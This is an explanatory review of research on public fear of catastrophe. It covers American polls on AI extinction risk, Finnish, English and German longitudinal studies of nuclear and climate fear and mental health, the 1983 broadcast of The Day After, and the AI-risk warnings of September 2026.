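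| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT made chatbots familiar to the public. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the changes since 2023 are too small to mean much. But Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern has kept rising among people under 30, and 55 percent of them are now more concerned than excited. People who choose this answer may be thinking of cheating in schools, faked videos or their jobs, and Pew's figures do not show how many have extinction in mind.

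Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and published the results in June 2026 as *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). On a five-point scale, 48.6 percent rated the risk that AI poses to society in the top two categories, compared with 34.7 percent for the risk to the average American and 24.1 percent for the risk to themselves. Views of the risk to society barely differed by party, but 57.4 percent of people aged 18 to 25 rated that risk in the top two categories, compared with 44.1 percent of those aged 65 and over.

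YouGov interviewed people for Yahoo about a week after the Wisconsin survey ended, so both sets of answers come from the same month. More than half of one sample thought that AI would probably destroy humanity, while less than a quarter of the other thought that it posed a high risk to them personally. Someone could hold both views literally only if they expected the destruction to come after their own death. Some people probably do expect that. Others may have used "AI will destroy humanity" to express a general dislike of where the technology is heading, much as some young people in the Hickman survey may have used "humanity is doomed". Only 26.5 percent of people in the Wisconsin survey agreed that it was wrong to create AI whatever its benefits, which is also hard to reconcile with a majority seriously expecting it to kill everyone.

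### Where AI ranks among people's worries

People rarely put AI near the top when they have to choose between issues. The 1 percent in Gallup's open question is the lowest figure, but AI ranks low even when pollsters include it in a list. Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, ranked it 29th of 39 issues in January 2026, though it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the year. In The Argument's poll, 6 percent of voters placed it among their top two issues.

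In that poll, belief in extinction also had little to do with people's priorities. Twenty-seven percent of voters thought extinction by AI likely, and 25 percent of all voters thought so without ranking AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. So about 7 percent of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI as a top issue, compared with about 5 percent of other voters. Rounding makes these estimates rough, but any difference is small, and most voters who ranked AI as a top issue did not think it would probably end humanity.

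"Don't care" in Jain's title is too strong. Like Ruth, some of these voters may be sincerely concerned about AI when asked but have more immediate things on their minds. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. They pointed out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Yank-Jacobs feared that only a crisis would get voters to focus on the issue. The adults Fiske described in the 1980s similarly expected to die in a nuclear war but seldom thought about it.

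AI also ranks below older threats as a possible cause of extinction. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 Americans in August 2025 to pick up to three causes they thought most likely.

| Cause of extinction | All adults | Aged 18 to 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 61% |
| Climate change | 34% | 49% |
| A pandemic | 26% | 20% |
| An asteroid | 22% | 13% |
| Robots or AI | 16% | 21% |

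Nuclear war still came first 34 years after the Cold War ended, and young people, who never lived through the Cold War, chose it slightly more often than older people did. This means that many of those who tell pollsters AI will probably destroy humanity would put two or three other dangers ahead of it. It doesn't mean that people think about nuclear war more than about AI, because a question about what could kill everyone naturally brings nuclear weapons to mind.

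### What the fear does to people

There is much less evidence on wellbeing for AI risk than for nuclear war or climate change. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey by the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of 402 American adults recruited online in June 2023. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Participants who were more neurotic or lonelier took a less favourable view of AI's large-scale impact. Those who were more agreeable, more familiar with technology, or had better social health (social competence, sociability and self-esteem) took a more favourable view.

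These findings resemble the link between climate anxiety and depression, and an anxious temperament could partly explain both. Loneliness could also lower a person's opinion of new technology in general. Guingrich and Graziano measured attitudes to AI rather than distress about it. Their sample was small, and their data are more than three years old.

Distress about extinction is also easy to confuse with distress about work. Suppose Ruth, after her baby is born, lies awake because she thinks AI may kill her child, and Helen, another bookkeeper, lies awake because new software may take her job. If a researcher asked both women how often worry about AI disturbed their sleep, they would give the same answer. Finding secure work might help Helen sleep better, but it would not help Ruth.

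The polls suggest that worry about extinction by AI and worry about losing work to it do not move together. In late 2024, 36 percent of Americans were concerned about extinction by AI, while 72 percent were not concerned about losing their own job or hours to it. Between March and June 2025, concern about extinction rose but fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March 2026 that 70 percent of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in general, up from 56 percent eleven months earlier. Scores on an "AI anxiety" scale that combined the two worries could rise because of layoffs while fear of extinction stayed the same.

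Few studies, if any, measure distress about extinction separately. Therapists have described clients who are afraid of AI, but their reports cannot show how common such clients are. We therefore do not know what share of people who expect an AI catastrophe suffer because of that belief, or whether the belief makes people unwell or unwell people are drawn to it. The average correlation of about 0.3 between climate anxiety and depression may not apply to AI, because it came from scales made up largely of symptoms.

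### How AI differs as something to fear

Experts disagree about AI more than they do about nuclear weapons or climate change. Hedrih notes that their estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that advanced AI causes extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation, range from extremely low to relatively high. Nobody in 1983 doubted that a hydrogen bomb would destroy a city, and climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. Someone who is frightened of AI can find an expert who thinks there is little to fear. This may make the fear easier to bear, but it also gives them a respectable reason to do nothing. It could instead leave them going over the arguments again and again, since there is no consensus to defer to.

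Some of the people who warn about AI also build it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and people in the industry were again prominent in the warnings of September 2026. Some physicists who had built the atomic bomb campaigned against it after 1945, but they were not selling it to the public. Oil companies, by contrast, spent years playing down climate change. Some listeners might find an AI company's warning more convincing because it seems to go against the company's interests. Others might dismiss it as a boast about how powerful the product is. Still others might wonder why a company would keep building something it thinks could kill everyone, and conclude that nobody is in control.

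Many people who fear AI also use it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* reports that 49 percent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, and about a quarter did so every day. In YouGov's poll for Yahoo, 58 percent had used a chatbot and 53 percent thought AI would probably destroy humanity, so at least 11 percent of adults had done the first and believed the second. Of those who had used a chatbot, 85 percent found chatbots helpful. People who feared nuclear weapons did not use them in daily life. People who worry about climate change do drive cars and heat their homes, but they cannot discuss the danger with a car as they can with a chatbot.

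Using AI every day might calm people or remind them of the threat. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance suggests that regular users would come to think AI safer, because depending on something they believe may kill their children is uncomfortable. The evidence conflicts. Guingrich and Graziano found that people more familiar with technology had a better opinion of AI, but in YouGov's late-2024 poll 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36 percent of all respondents. The same person could hold both views. A software engineer, for example, may enjoy working with AI and still think that a much more capable system could be catastrophic.

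## Studies that followed the same people for years

In December 1990 and January 1991, as the United States and its allies prepared for war with Iraq, 1,518 teenagers in ten Finnish high schools filled in a questionnaire during a lesson. One question asked how often they had been afraid of nuclear war in the past four weeks. The last forms came in on 16 January, the day before the Gulf War began. Kari Poikolainen and colleagues questioned some of them again in 1995 and reported the results in *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*. They knew of no earlier study that had followed the mental health of people who feared nuclear war.

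### Finnish teenagers before the Gulf War

Only 709 of the teenagers agreed to give their names for a follow-up. They resembled the anonymous ones in trait anxiety (a general tendency to feel anxious), self-esteem and most other ways, though they reported slightly more complaints such as headaches and tiredness. Of those eligible, 92 percent answered in 1995. Poikolainen's team left out 23 people who had used mental health services in 1991 or earlier, because their problems might have begun before the fear, and two more whose answers were incomplete. That left 626 people, 400 of them women.

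The follow-up used the General Health Questionnaire, which has 36 questions about problems such as strain, depression, sleeplessness and loss of confidence. The team counted anyone who reported at least five problems as having a common mental disorder. Nearly a third of the young adults met that threshold, so the label must include many people with temporary difficulties.

| Answers in 1990–91 | People | Common mental disorder in 1995 | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after adjustment |
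|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never feared nuclear war | 262 | 63 (24%) | 1 | 1 |
| Feared it less than once a week | 223 | 72 (32%) | 1.51 | 1.35 |
| Feared it once a week or more | 141 | 59 (42%) | 2.27 | 2.01 |
| Low trait anxiety | 193 | 26 (13%) | 1 | 1 |
| Medium trait anxiety | 290 | 95 (33%) | 3.13 | 2.58 |
| High trait anxiety | 143 | 73 (51%) | 6.70 | 4.48 |

Of the 141 people who worried weekly about nuclear war, 59 (42 percent) had a disorder, compared with 63 of the 262 (24 percent) who had never feared it. The researchers described the odds ratio of 2.27 as a twofold risk, but the weekly worriers' risk was only about 1.7 times as high, because odds ratios overstate differences in risk when a problem is common. If the weekly worriers had had the same rate of disorder as those without fear, about 34 of them would have had one instead of 59.

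The adjusted figures account for trait anxiety and an "immature defence style", the researchers' term for handling bad feelings through habits such as denial, projection or acting out. The adjusted odds ratio is 2.05 in the paper's abstract and 2.01 in its table, a negligible difference. People who had feared nuclear war less than once a week did not clearly differ from those who had never feared it.

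Trait anxiety predicted disorder better than fear of nuclear war did. The group of teenagers with high trait anxiety was about as large as the group that feared nuclear war every week, but 51 percent of the anxious group had a disorder five years later, compared with 13 percent of the calmest group. Poikolainen and colleagues argue that confounders probably do not explain the remaining link between fear and disorder, because adjustment changed the odds ratio so little. This makes confounding by the traits they measured well less likely, but some of the remaining link may be due to temperament that the trait anxiety scale missed.

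Earlier illness is a bigger problem. The team used the General Health Questionnaire only in 1995, so it avoided counting old problems as new ones mainly by leaving out the 23 people who had sought help. A sixteen-year-old who was already depressed but had told nobody would have stayed in the analysis. Her scores for trait depression and physical complaints would have partly reflected her state, and neither made much difference to the result. The questionnaire also asks how people have changed recently, so it is more likely to pick up new problems than old ones. But someone who had a bad spell at sixteen and another at twenty-one would look like a new case.

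Fear of nuclear war probably also faded in those five years. American high-school seniors worried about it much less by the mid-1990s. If young Finns were similar, any harm from the fear must have outlasted it. That is possible, since a year of fear at sixteen could damage someone's friendships or exam results. An anxious temperament is a simpler explanation, because it would still have been there in 1995.

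Poikolainen and colleagues concluded that the fear might help to cause mental disorders or might only be a sign of vulnerability, and that doctors should take it seriously either way. Beardslee's 1986 judgment that no study had shown the nuclear threat to cause serious psychological illness in young people therefore still stood. But the Finnish study gives good reason to be concerned about a teenager who is afraid of war every week.

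### English thirty-year-olds and the climate

The Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children (ALSPAC) has followed people born in and around Bristol since birth. Between November 2021 and May 2022, when they were about 30, they reported how concerned they were about the impact of climate change. Forty percent were very concerned, 48 percent somewhat concerned, and 12 percent not very or not at all concerned. *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* (Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith, 2025) compared these answers with the same people's wellbeing about a year later and their depression and anxiety up to two years later.

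The paper is a registered report, so reviewers approved its questions and methods before the researchers had seen the mental health data. This prevented the researchers from trying several analyses and publishing only the most striking one. It also meant that a dull result would not stop the paper from being published.

The researchers first drew a diagram of what they thought caused what. A dashed arrow from people's concern about the climate to their later mental health represents the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Two other arrows, from people's background and earlier mental health to both their concern and their later mental health, represent confounding. Suppose that Leo, the invented man who became depressed after losing his job, was depressed at 28, reported in ALSPAC at 30 that he was very concerned about the climate, and was still depressed at 32. In a follow-up that began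 at 30, his concern would seem to have come before his depression.

The remedy is to compare Leo with people who were equally depressed at 28 but less concerned at 30. Major-Smith and colleagues adjusted for earlier mental health and wellbeing, two personality traits measured at 13 (including neuroticism), sex, ethnicity, education, income, relationships, children, and the parents' depression and anxiety. If the diagram is right and the measurements are good, the remaining association is the effect of concern. No analysis of the data can prove that the diagram is right.

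There turned out to be very little to explain away. These are the average scores before any adjustment:

| Concern about climate change at 30 | Depression (0 to 30) | Anxiety (0 to 21) | Wellbeing (14 to 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all or not very | 8.3 | 5.8 | 45.9 |
| Somewhat | 8.0 | 5.4 | 47.0 |
| Very | 8.6 | 6.0 | 47.1 |

The very concerned were about a tenth of a standard deviation more depressed and anxious than the somewhat concerned, but hardly differed from people who cared little about the subject. Their wellbeing was, if anything, slightly better. After adjustment, all the differences were close to zero.

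The link in ALSPAC was already tiny before adjustment for earlier mental health, so earlier mental health cannot be the main reason this result differs from the correlation of about 0.3 that Gago and colleagues found between climate anxiety and poor wellbeing. The more likely reason is that ALSPAC's questions were about concern rather than symptoms.

Missing data are the study's main weakness. The analysis covered 5,146 people who had answered the climate question or at least one of the later questionnaires. On average, 23 percent of them had not answered a given item, and because there were so many items, only about 420 people had answered everything. The researchers filled the gaps by multiple imputation. If a participant had not reported her income, for example, they estimated it from her other answers, such as her education and neighbourhood. They did this 50 times with some random variation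 and combined the results.

This works if the other answers capture any differences between people with missing answers and the rest. The results would be misleading if distress about the climate had made people drop out. Major-Smith and colleagues think that unlikely, because ALSPAC is mainly a health study and the climate questions were a small part of it. Analysing only the 420 people with complete data gave consistent results, but with much more uncertainty.

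The study could also have missed a small effect. Simulations with 1,000 complete cases detected a difference of 0.25 standard deviations (about 1.5 points on the depression scale) about three times in four, a difference of 0.2 only a little more than half the time, and a difference of 0.1 less than one time in five. By a standard conversion, the Finnish odds ratio of 2.01 is equivalent to nearly 0.4 standard deviations, so the English study would probably have detected an effect that large.

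The adjustment for earlier mental health might still have hidden an older harm. ALSPAC has asked about climate change only once, so nobody knows how concerned the participants were at 20. If worry about the climate had already made a woman anxious by 25, the adjustment would remove that harm from the result. The study is good evidence that concern at 30 did little to mental health in the next two years, but it does not cover the years when people first learned about the threat. Bristol is also not typical of Britain. It was the first British city to declare a climate emergency, and concerned people there may find it easy to meet others who feel the same.

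### Small links in larger studies

Larger follow-up studies have found slightly more. In *Climate change worry and the association with future depression and anxiety*, Collery and Niedzwiedz used surveys that asked 5,155 adults in 11 European countries about climate worry between 2020 and 2022, and about their mental health later in 2022. People who were very or extremely worried had 1.38 times the odds of clinically significant anxiety compared with those who were less worried. If 10 percent of the less worried had such anxiety, about 13 percent of the worried would. Worry had no clear link to depression or disturbed sleep.

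Collery and Niedzwiedz did not adjust for earlier mental health, so some of the worried people may already have been anxious. The odds ratio of 1.38 is equivalent to a little less than 0.2 standard deviations, an effect the English study could easily have missed. The two results are therefore compatible, especially since the European study found little sign of a link in Britain.

The results differed between countries in ways that are hard to interpret. The odds ratio for anxiety was 2.0 in Slovenia and 2.8 in Italy, but the Italian sample was small and the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 8. Italians were also the least worried population, at 30 percent. In Portugal, where 64 percent were worried, worry was not clearly linked to any of the three outcomes. Collery and Niedzwiedz ran 33 tests, covering three outcomes in 11 countries, so one or two apparent links would be expected by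 chance.

In New Zealand, McBride, Hammond and colleagues (2021) followed 13,453 adults from one yearly survey to the next. After adjusting for earlier distress, they found that people who were more concerned about climate change had slightly more psychological distress at the next survey. This link was no stronger among younger adults, and concern did not predict lower life satisfaction.

Two headlines about this study could leave readers with opposite impressions. Kara-Yakoubian (2022), in *Longitudinal study finds no association between climate concern and life satisfaction*, emphasized the reassuring half of the result. Scimex's *Climate concern worsens mental health one year later* focused on the other half and presented a small statistical link as cause and effect. The researchers controlled for gender and social position, but two measurements are not enough to separate a passing rise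 in someone's distress from their usual level.

Distress may also make people worry about the climate. *Disentangling climate worry and psychological distress* (2026) examined answers from 34,318 people in Understanding Society, the British household survey, and found that climate beliefs predicted later distress and distress predicted later climate beliefs. Beliefs about responsibility had the clearest link with distress. An earlier draft, based on 61,761 people, found the same two-way pattern, but beliefs about the consequences of climate change had the clearest link instead, so it would be unwise to rely on either version for which beliefs had the clearest link.

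Williams and colleagues (2024) questioned the same people repeatedly for *Climate anxiety and its association with health behaviours and generalized anxiety* and found that their climate anxiety did not rise and fall with their general anxiety. This counts against the idea that climate anxiety is only general anxiety, at least in the short term. When people were more anxious about the climate than usual, they drank more alcohol, but their other health habits did not change.

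### Why fear and concern may have different results

The Finnish study found a sizeable link between fear and later illness, while the English study found almost none for concern. The most obvious difference is in what the researchers asked. The Finnish researchers asked about an experience, and 23 percent of the teenagers reported feeling afraid of nuclear war at least once a week. In the English study, 88 percent of participants were somewhat or very concerned about the climate, and an opinion that common reveals little about anyone's state of mind. Diamond and Bachman drew a similar contrast between nuclear despair and nuclear concern.

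German research on fear of war has similar findings. *War-related and psychological predictors of experiential and physiological fear of war*, a national survey of 2,530 people, measured felt fear and bodily fear separately. Felt fear was more common and depended a good deal on which war people had in mind. Bodily fear was more closely tied to childhood adversity, low trust in other people and difficulty managing emotions. People were surveyed only once, but the results suggest that answers about strong fear partly reflect existing vulnerability, while answers about concern mostly reflect whether people follow the news.

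Not every study fits this pattern. According to *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, Klaus Boehnke and Shalom Schwartz found in the 1990s that university students who feared war had more trait anxiety but not worse mental health. This suggests that fear of war is not always a sign of illness and may sometimes reflect an anxious temperament, which some people live with well.

Age may matter too. The Finns were between 15 and 19 when they described their fear, and the English were about 30. A frightening idea may do more damage to someone who is still deciding what to study and whether the future is worth planning for, as Escalona thought in the 1960s. The New Zealand study found no difference between younger and older people, but it included only adults. The Finnish and English age groups did not overlap, so comparing the two studies cannot separate the effect of age from the effects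 of their other differences.

The Finnish study also controlled less well for earlier illness, which would widen the difference between the two results. Major-Smith and colleagues had questionnaires on depression, anxiety and wellbeing from years before they asked about the climate, while Poikolainen and colleagues had trait scores and a record of who had sought help. This and the difference in the questions are probably the main reasons the results disagree. Both explanations favour the view that frequent fear is more often a sign of existing distress than a cause of it, although a modest harmful effect on some teenagers remains possible.

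### Does action cure anxiety?

*Do Climate Anxiety and Pro-Environmental Behaviour Affect One Another?* (McLean, 2024) documents that mental health specialists routinely recommend environmental action to people who feel overwhelmed by climate change. The advice is attractive because it promises both to help the patient and to reduce emissions. If acting does relieve anxiety, and anxiety also makes people act, then fear would lead people to do useful work, and the work would end the fear. Ruth, the invented person who slept better after joining a campaign group, may be an example.

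McLean surveyed 700 adults in Australia and New Zealand once a month for five months. She compared each person's answers across months to see whether people were less anxious than usual in the month after they had taken more action than usual, and whether they took more or less action after an unusually anxious month. She found no evidence of either effect.

Most of McLean's participants, however, scored very low on the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, so their anxiety could not fall much. A monthly survey would also miss relief that lasted only one evening.

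Major-Smith and colleagues tested the related idea that action protects concerned people from harm. They counted how many of 17 actions, such as flying less, eating less meat and reducing household waste, each participant had taken because of climate change. The average was about five. They also asked whether participants thought their actions, however small, would make a difference, and 52 percent said yes.

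Neither taking action nor believing that it mattered changed the result. Among very concerned people, the average depression score was 8.6 for those who thought their actions mattered and 8.5 for those who did not or were unsure. Contrary to the advice to act, the model predicted a score of 7.5 for a very concerned person who had taken none of the 17 actions for climate reasons, and 9.7 for one who had taken 15. Major-Smith and colleagues rightly regard this pattern as weak, because it varied with the outcome and the level of concern. People who did more also reported slightly better wellbeing.

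These figures are weaker evidence against the popular advice than they seem. Concern did no measurable harm in this group, so action had nothing to prevent. The list also counted someone who had skipped meat once the same as a vegetarian, and people could do nearly everything on it alone. Major-Smith and colleagues point out that earlier research found collective action to be protective, and suggest that company and support may matter more than the action itself.

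The longest follow-up study of collective action began in Germany in 1985, when Klaus Boehnke and colleagues first questioned a group of young people with an average age of 14, some of them active in the peace movement. The researchers questioned the group again every three and a half years. *Adolescent political activism and long-term happiness* (Boehnke and Wong, 2011) analyses the first seven rounds, which cover 21 years. It separates "microworries", about oneself, from "macroworries", about larger groups or the world. At the start the activists had fewer microworries and more macroworries than other teenagers, and in their mid-thirties they still worried relatively more about the world.

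Boehnke and Wong also looked at people who in 1985 had thought the threat of nuclear war was high. Twenty-one years later, those who had not been active reported worse mental health than those who had. They concluded that failing to act on a perceived threat is a long-term risk to mental health. This is the strongest evidence for the advice, because it concerns shared political action, which the climate studies mostly left out.

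But the activists already had fewer private worries at 14. Confident teenagers with supportive parents may be more likely both to join a march and to be well at 35, and the study did not assign teenagers to the peace movement at random. The German study therefore shows that people who perceived a grave threat and campaigned against it did well in later life, but it is weaker evidence that campaigning would help a frightened teenager. *Developmental Trajectories of Political Engagement from Adolescence to Mid-Adulthood* (Shani, Horn and Boehnke, 2020) continues the work with ten rounds of the survey and describes the participants as activists and sympathisers of the peace movement. Sympathisers are a better comparison group than indifferent teenagers would be, but a narrower one than the whole population.

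Studies of other activists have had mixed results. *Resentment Is Like Drinking Poison?*, a paper on political division and health, cites one in which people who had attended a rally or march in young adulthood took more risks with their health later in life. In another, people who took part in politics outside elections had very slightly more symptoms of depression.

Feeling able to influence events does not clearly protect people either. In the British household study, those who believed that individuals can affect political decisions seemed the most vulnerable to distress connected with their climate beliefs. They may feel guilty whenever they aren't trying to change government policy, a guilt that people can escape if they think nothing will help.

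## Two public shocks: a 1983 film and the AI warnings of September 2026

On Sunday 20 November 1983, the American television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about ordinary people in Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence before, during and after a nuclear attack. About 100 million people watched it, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, a history of the broadcast (Overpeck, 2012). The broadcast gave American researchers a chance to study what happens when a whole country thinks about a catastrophe in the same week, which studies that follow the effects of long-held worry over years can't show.

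Campaigners on both sides expected the film to change minds. Supporters of a nuclear freeze got advance copies, planned viewing parties and coached their members for interviews. Supporters of deterrence feared that it would frighten the public into supporting bad policy, and the White House communications director, David Gergen, complained that it would leave many people "feeling a sense of hopelessness". Doctors in Physicians for Social Responsibility, an antinuclear group, expected viewers to be distressed and cleared their schedules for the following day. But the hotlines for upset viewers received few calls.

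### What changed after the broadcast

The broadcast date was known in advance, so researchers could question people beforehand. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) describes a national telephone survey of 510 people earlier that evening and 418 after the film ended. Support for a mutual freeze did not change, and neither did opposition to unilateral disarmament or people's views on how likely or how terrible a nuclear war would be. With samples of this size, the researchers could have missed a shift of less than about five points in support for the freeze, but they would have noticed the mass conversion that campaigners were hoping for.

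The only clear change favoured President Reagan. The interviewers asked whether Reagan or Walter Mondale, a Democrat running for president, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. The share who refused to name either man rose from 47 percent before the film to 58 percent after it. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), a later paper on the same project, calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, may also have contributed by appearing on ABC straight after the film to say that American policy had always aimed to prevent nuclear war.

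The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak questioned the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, which makes small changes easier to detect. Their paper, *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), reports that people were thinking about nuclear war more after the broadcast. They rated their chances of surviving one lower, had less desire to survive it and felt less able to help prevent it. But they were also more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

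Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the publicity had contributed to the film's impact, which is plausible after weeks of newspaper and television coverage. But this also means the study had no unaffected group to compare the viewers with. Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva missile talks three days after the broadcast, which could have put nuclear war on people's minds too.

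Fiske's review covered many more studies of the film. Stuart Oskamp and his colleagues, and separately Feldman and Sigelman, found that people pictured nuclear war as bleaker after the film. People expected less food, less medical care, fewer survivors and more social chaos, and they doubted that the country could rebuild. In Oskamp's study, young and politically inexperienced people were especially likely to say they had learned a lot. Feldman and Sigelman found that less-educated viewers became more worried, and that people thought about nuclear war more if they had read about the film or discussed it. The extra thinking faded after several weeks.

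Cross and Saxe (1984), in *The Day After*, surveyed 435 randomly chosen residents of the Boston area. Like the other researchers, they found that people thought more about nuclear war but did not change their policy views. Fiske cites about a dozen reports in all, and none found an effect on policy preferences. The researchers questioned national, local and classroom samples between a few minutes and a few months after the broadcast.

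Fiske concluded that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense of political influence, whereas Schofield and Pavelchak found that this sense weakened. If Schofield and Pavelchak are right, a film that shows only the horror can make people feel more helpless. But when interviewed, the same people also reported being more willing to act, so feeling helpless and wanting to help can evidently increase together.

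The film distressed viewers, but only briefly. Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, measured the mood of 37 people immediately before and after they watched. Their average score on a standard anxiety questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80, rose from 41 to 55. Nineteen of them filled it in again three days later, and their average had returned to its starting level. There is no follow-up data for the other 18. Most of the volunteers had answered notices at a Unitarian church and a medical school, and 13 were active in antinuclear groups. Daniel and colleagues also compared their results with an older experiment, in which a film about accidents in a woodworking shop had raised students' anxiety by about as much.

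Children seem to have coped too. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986) reports a telephone survey of a random sample of parents the night after the broadcast. The film had not upset children very much overall, though older children had been more upset than younger ones, presumably because they understood what it meant.

### Salience and existing opinions

Fiske concluded that the film and the publicity around it had mainly made people think more about nuclear war, which in her account strengthens existing leanings. People who dwell on a subject develop the thoughts they already have about it and feel more strongly, and they are more likely to act on an attitude while it is on their minds. A film about nuclear war should therefore make supporters of the freeze and supporters of deterrence each more convinced of their own position.

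Two families who appeared on the *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour*, a public-television news programme, responded this way. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called the film propaganda meant to stop Americans from defending themselves. The Bartons, who supported the freeze, thought it would shake people out of their complacency. Overpeck notes that both families saw the film as an argument against deterrence and disagreed only about whether that was a good thing.

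An earlier and quite different film had much the same effects. In 1970 Donald Granberg and Norman Faye studied people's reactions to *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*. Viewers became more anxious and had less desire to survive a nuclear war, but their policy preferences did not change.

A weakness of the salience account is that it can fit almost any result. Average opinion could stay the same because the two sides moved apart or because nobody moved. Adams took age, education, sex and party into account and still found no marked shifts in attitude, so there is little sign that the film polarised policy views. Fiske gives simpler reasons why those views held steady. Most people already supported a mutual freeze, which left little room for an increase, and the film did not discuss policy or what a citizen could do. The account works better for thoughts and feelings, which did become more extreme.

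### Phone calls, letters and one influential viewer

Two reports of how many people contacted the authorities seem to conflict but can both be true. Overpeck writes that the White House received so many calls that its operators needed a day to count them, while Fiske, citing Schofield and Pavelchak, says there was no flood of calls or mail to the White House, Congress, the networks or the newspapers. A few thousand calls will keep a switchboard busy all day without amounting to a flood. ABC reported about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers. Crossen and colleagues examined communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not started a new antinuclear crusade.

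Requests for information did rise. Viewers called an antinuclear telephone number given on television and contacted Physicians for Social Responsibility, mostly to learn more rather than to join a campaign. The response was modest for the largest audience a television film had ever had, but it suggests that some frightened people wanted to know what to do next.

The film also came after the movement against nuclear weapons had grown large. At least 500,000 people had marched in New York in June 1982, and Powell notes that public expectations of nuclear war peaked that year and were already falling when ABC showed the film. By the time of the march, churches, scientists and celebrities had endorsed a specific proposal, the freeze, and local groups had been organising for it. The film could have drawn viewers into the movement, but it could not have created it.

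Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After*, an article for a military history website, that the film mattered because Reagan saw it. He watched it at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig believes that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a sharp reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy towards the Soviet Union. Overpeck is more doubtful, since Reagan went on placing new missiles in Europe and sped up missile defence research. Soviet forces also came close to mistaking a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack in early November 1983, so nobody can isolate the film's share of the change. But if Craig is even partly right, surveys of the public missed the film's most important effect, which did not depend on public pressure.

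### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on the social network X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), a post in a personal newsletter, reported 104 million views by the next day. A view on X may mean only that someone scrolled past, so this figure may not be comparable to the similar-sized audience for *The Day After*.

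The story was unusual because of the reply from inside the company. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger agreed with Coxon and said Anthropic had no plan yet. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026), an anonymous blog post, quotes him as writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." In his view, the odds of this happening in the next ten years were higher than one in ten.

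Coxon then told the BBC that people building the technology were frightened, and that some colleagues had looked at rural property. A house in the country might protect a researcher's family from some disasters, but it does nothing to prevent them. The survivalists of the 1980s responded to the threat of nuclear war in a similar way.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that companies should limit how fast AI systems gain new abilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all endorsed it. Politicians were divided. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called for the country to "pump the brakes" until it had safety rules (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, only about losing the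 AI race, and later called the fears a hoax. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, a prominent sceptic, said Terminator scenarios distracted from real problems.

### What the September polls measured

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for POLITICO between 13 and 15 September. Sixty-three percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity. Seventeen percent called it almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent saw a moderate one. Another 22 percent saw little or no risk. Forty-eight percent said AI was already good enough and that companies should pause development, while 31 percent wanted them to continue.

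*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 70 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60 percent of Trump voters. Support for a pause was 58 percent among Harris voters and 44 percent among Trump voters. About a quarter of the public thought that AI leaders were issuing the warnings as a marketing stunt. The poll asked about risk and policy rather than feelings, so it does not support the title's claim that most Americans are terrified.

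The ten-point difference between the 63 percent and the 53 percent in YouGov's poll for Yahoo in October 2025 doesn't show that the warnings moved public opinion, because the two polls used different questions. Other polls in 2026 also used different questions. SmarterArticles treats the difference as a change in opinion when it says that the September week moved the numbers.

| Poll | What it asked, in paraphrase | Result |
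|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo, October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Jain, May to June 2026 | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | 27% likely (registered voters) |
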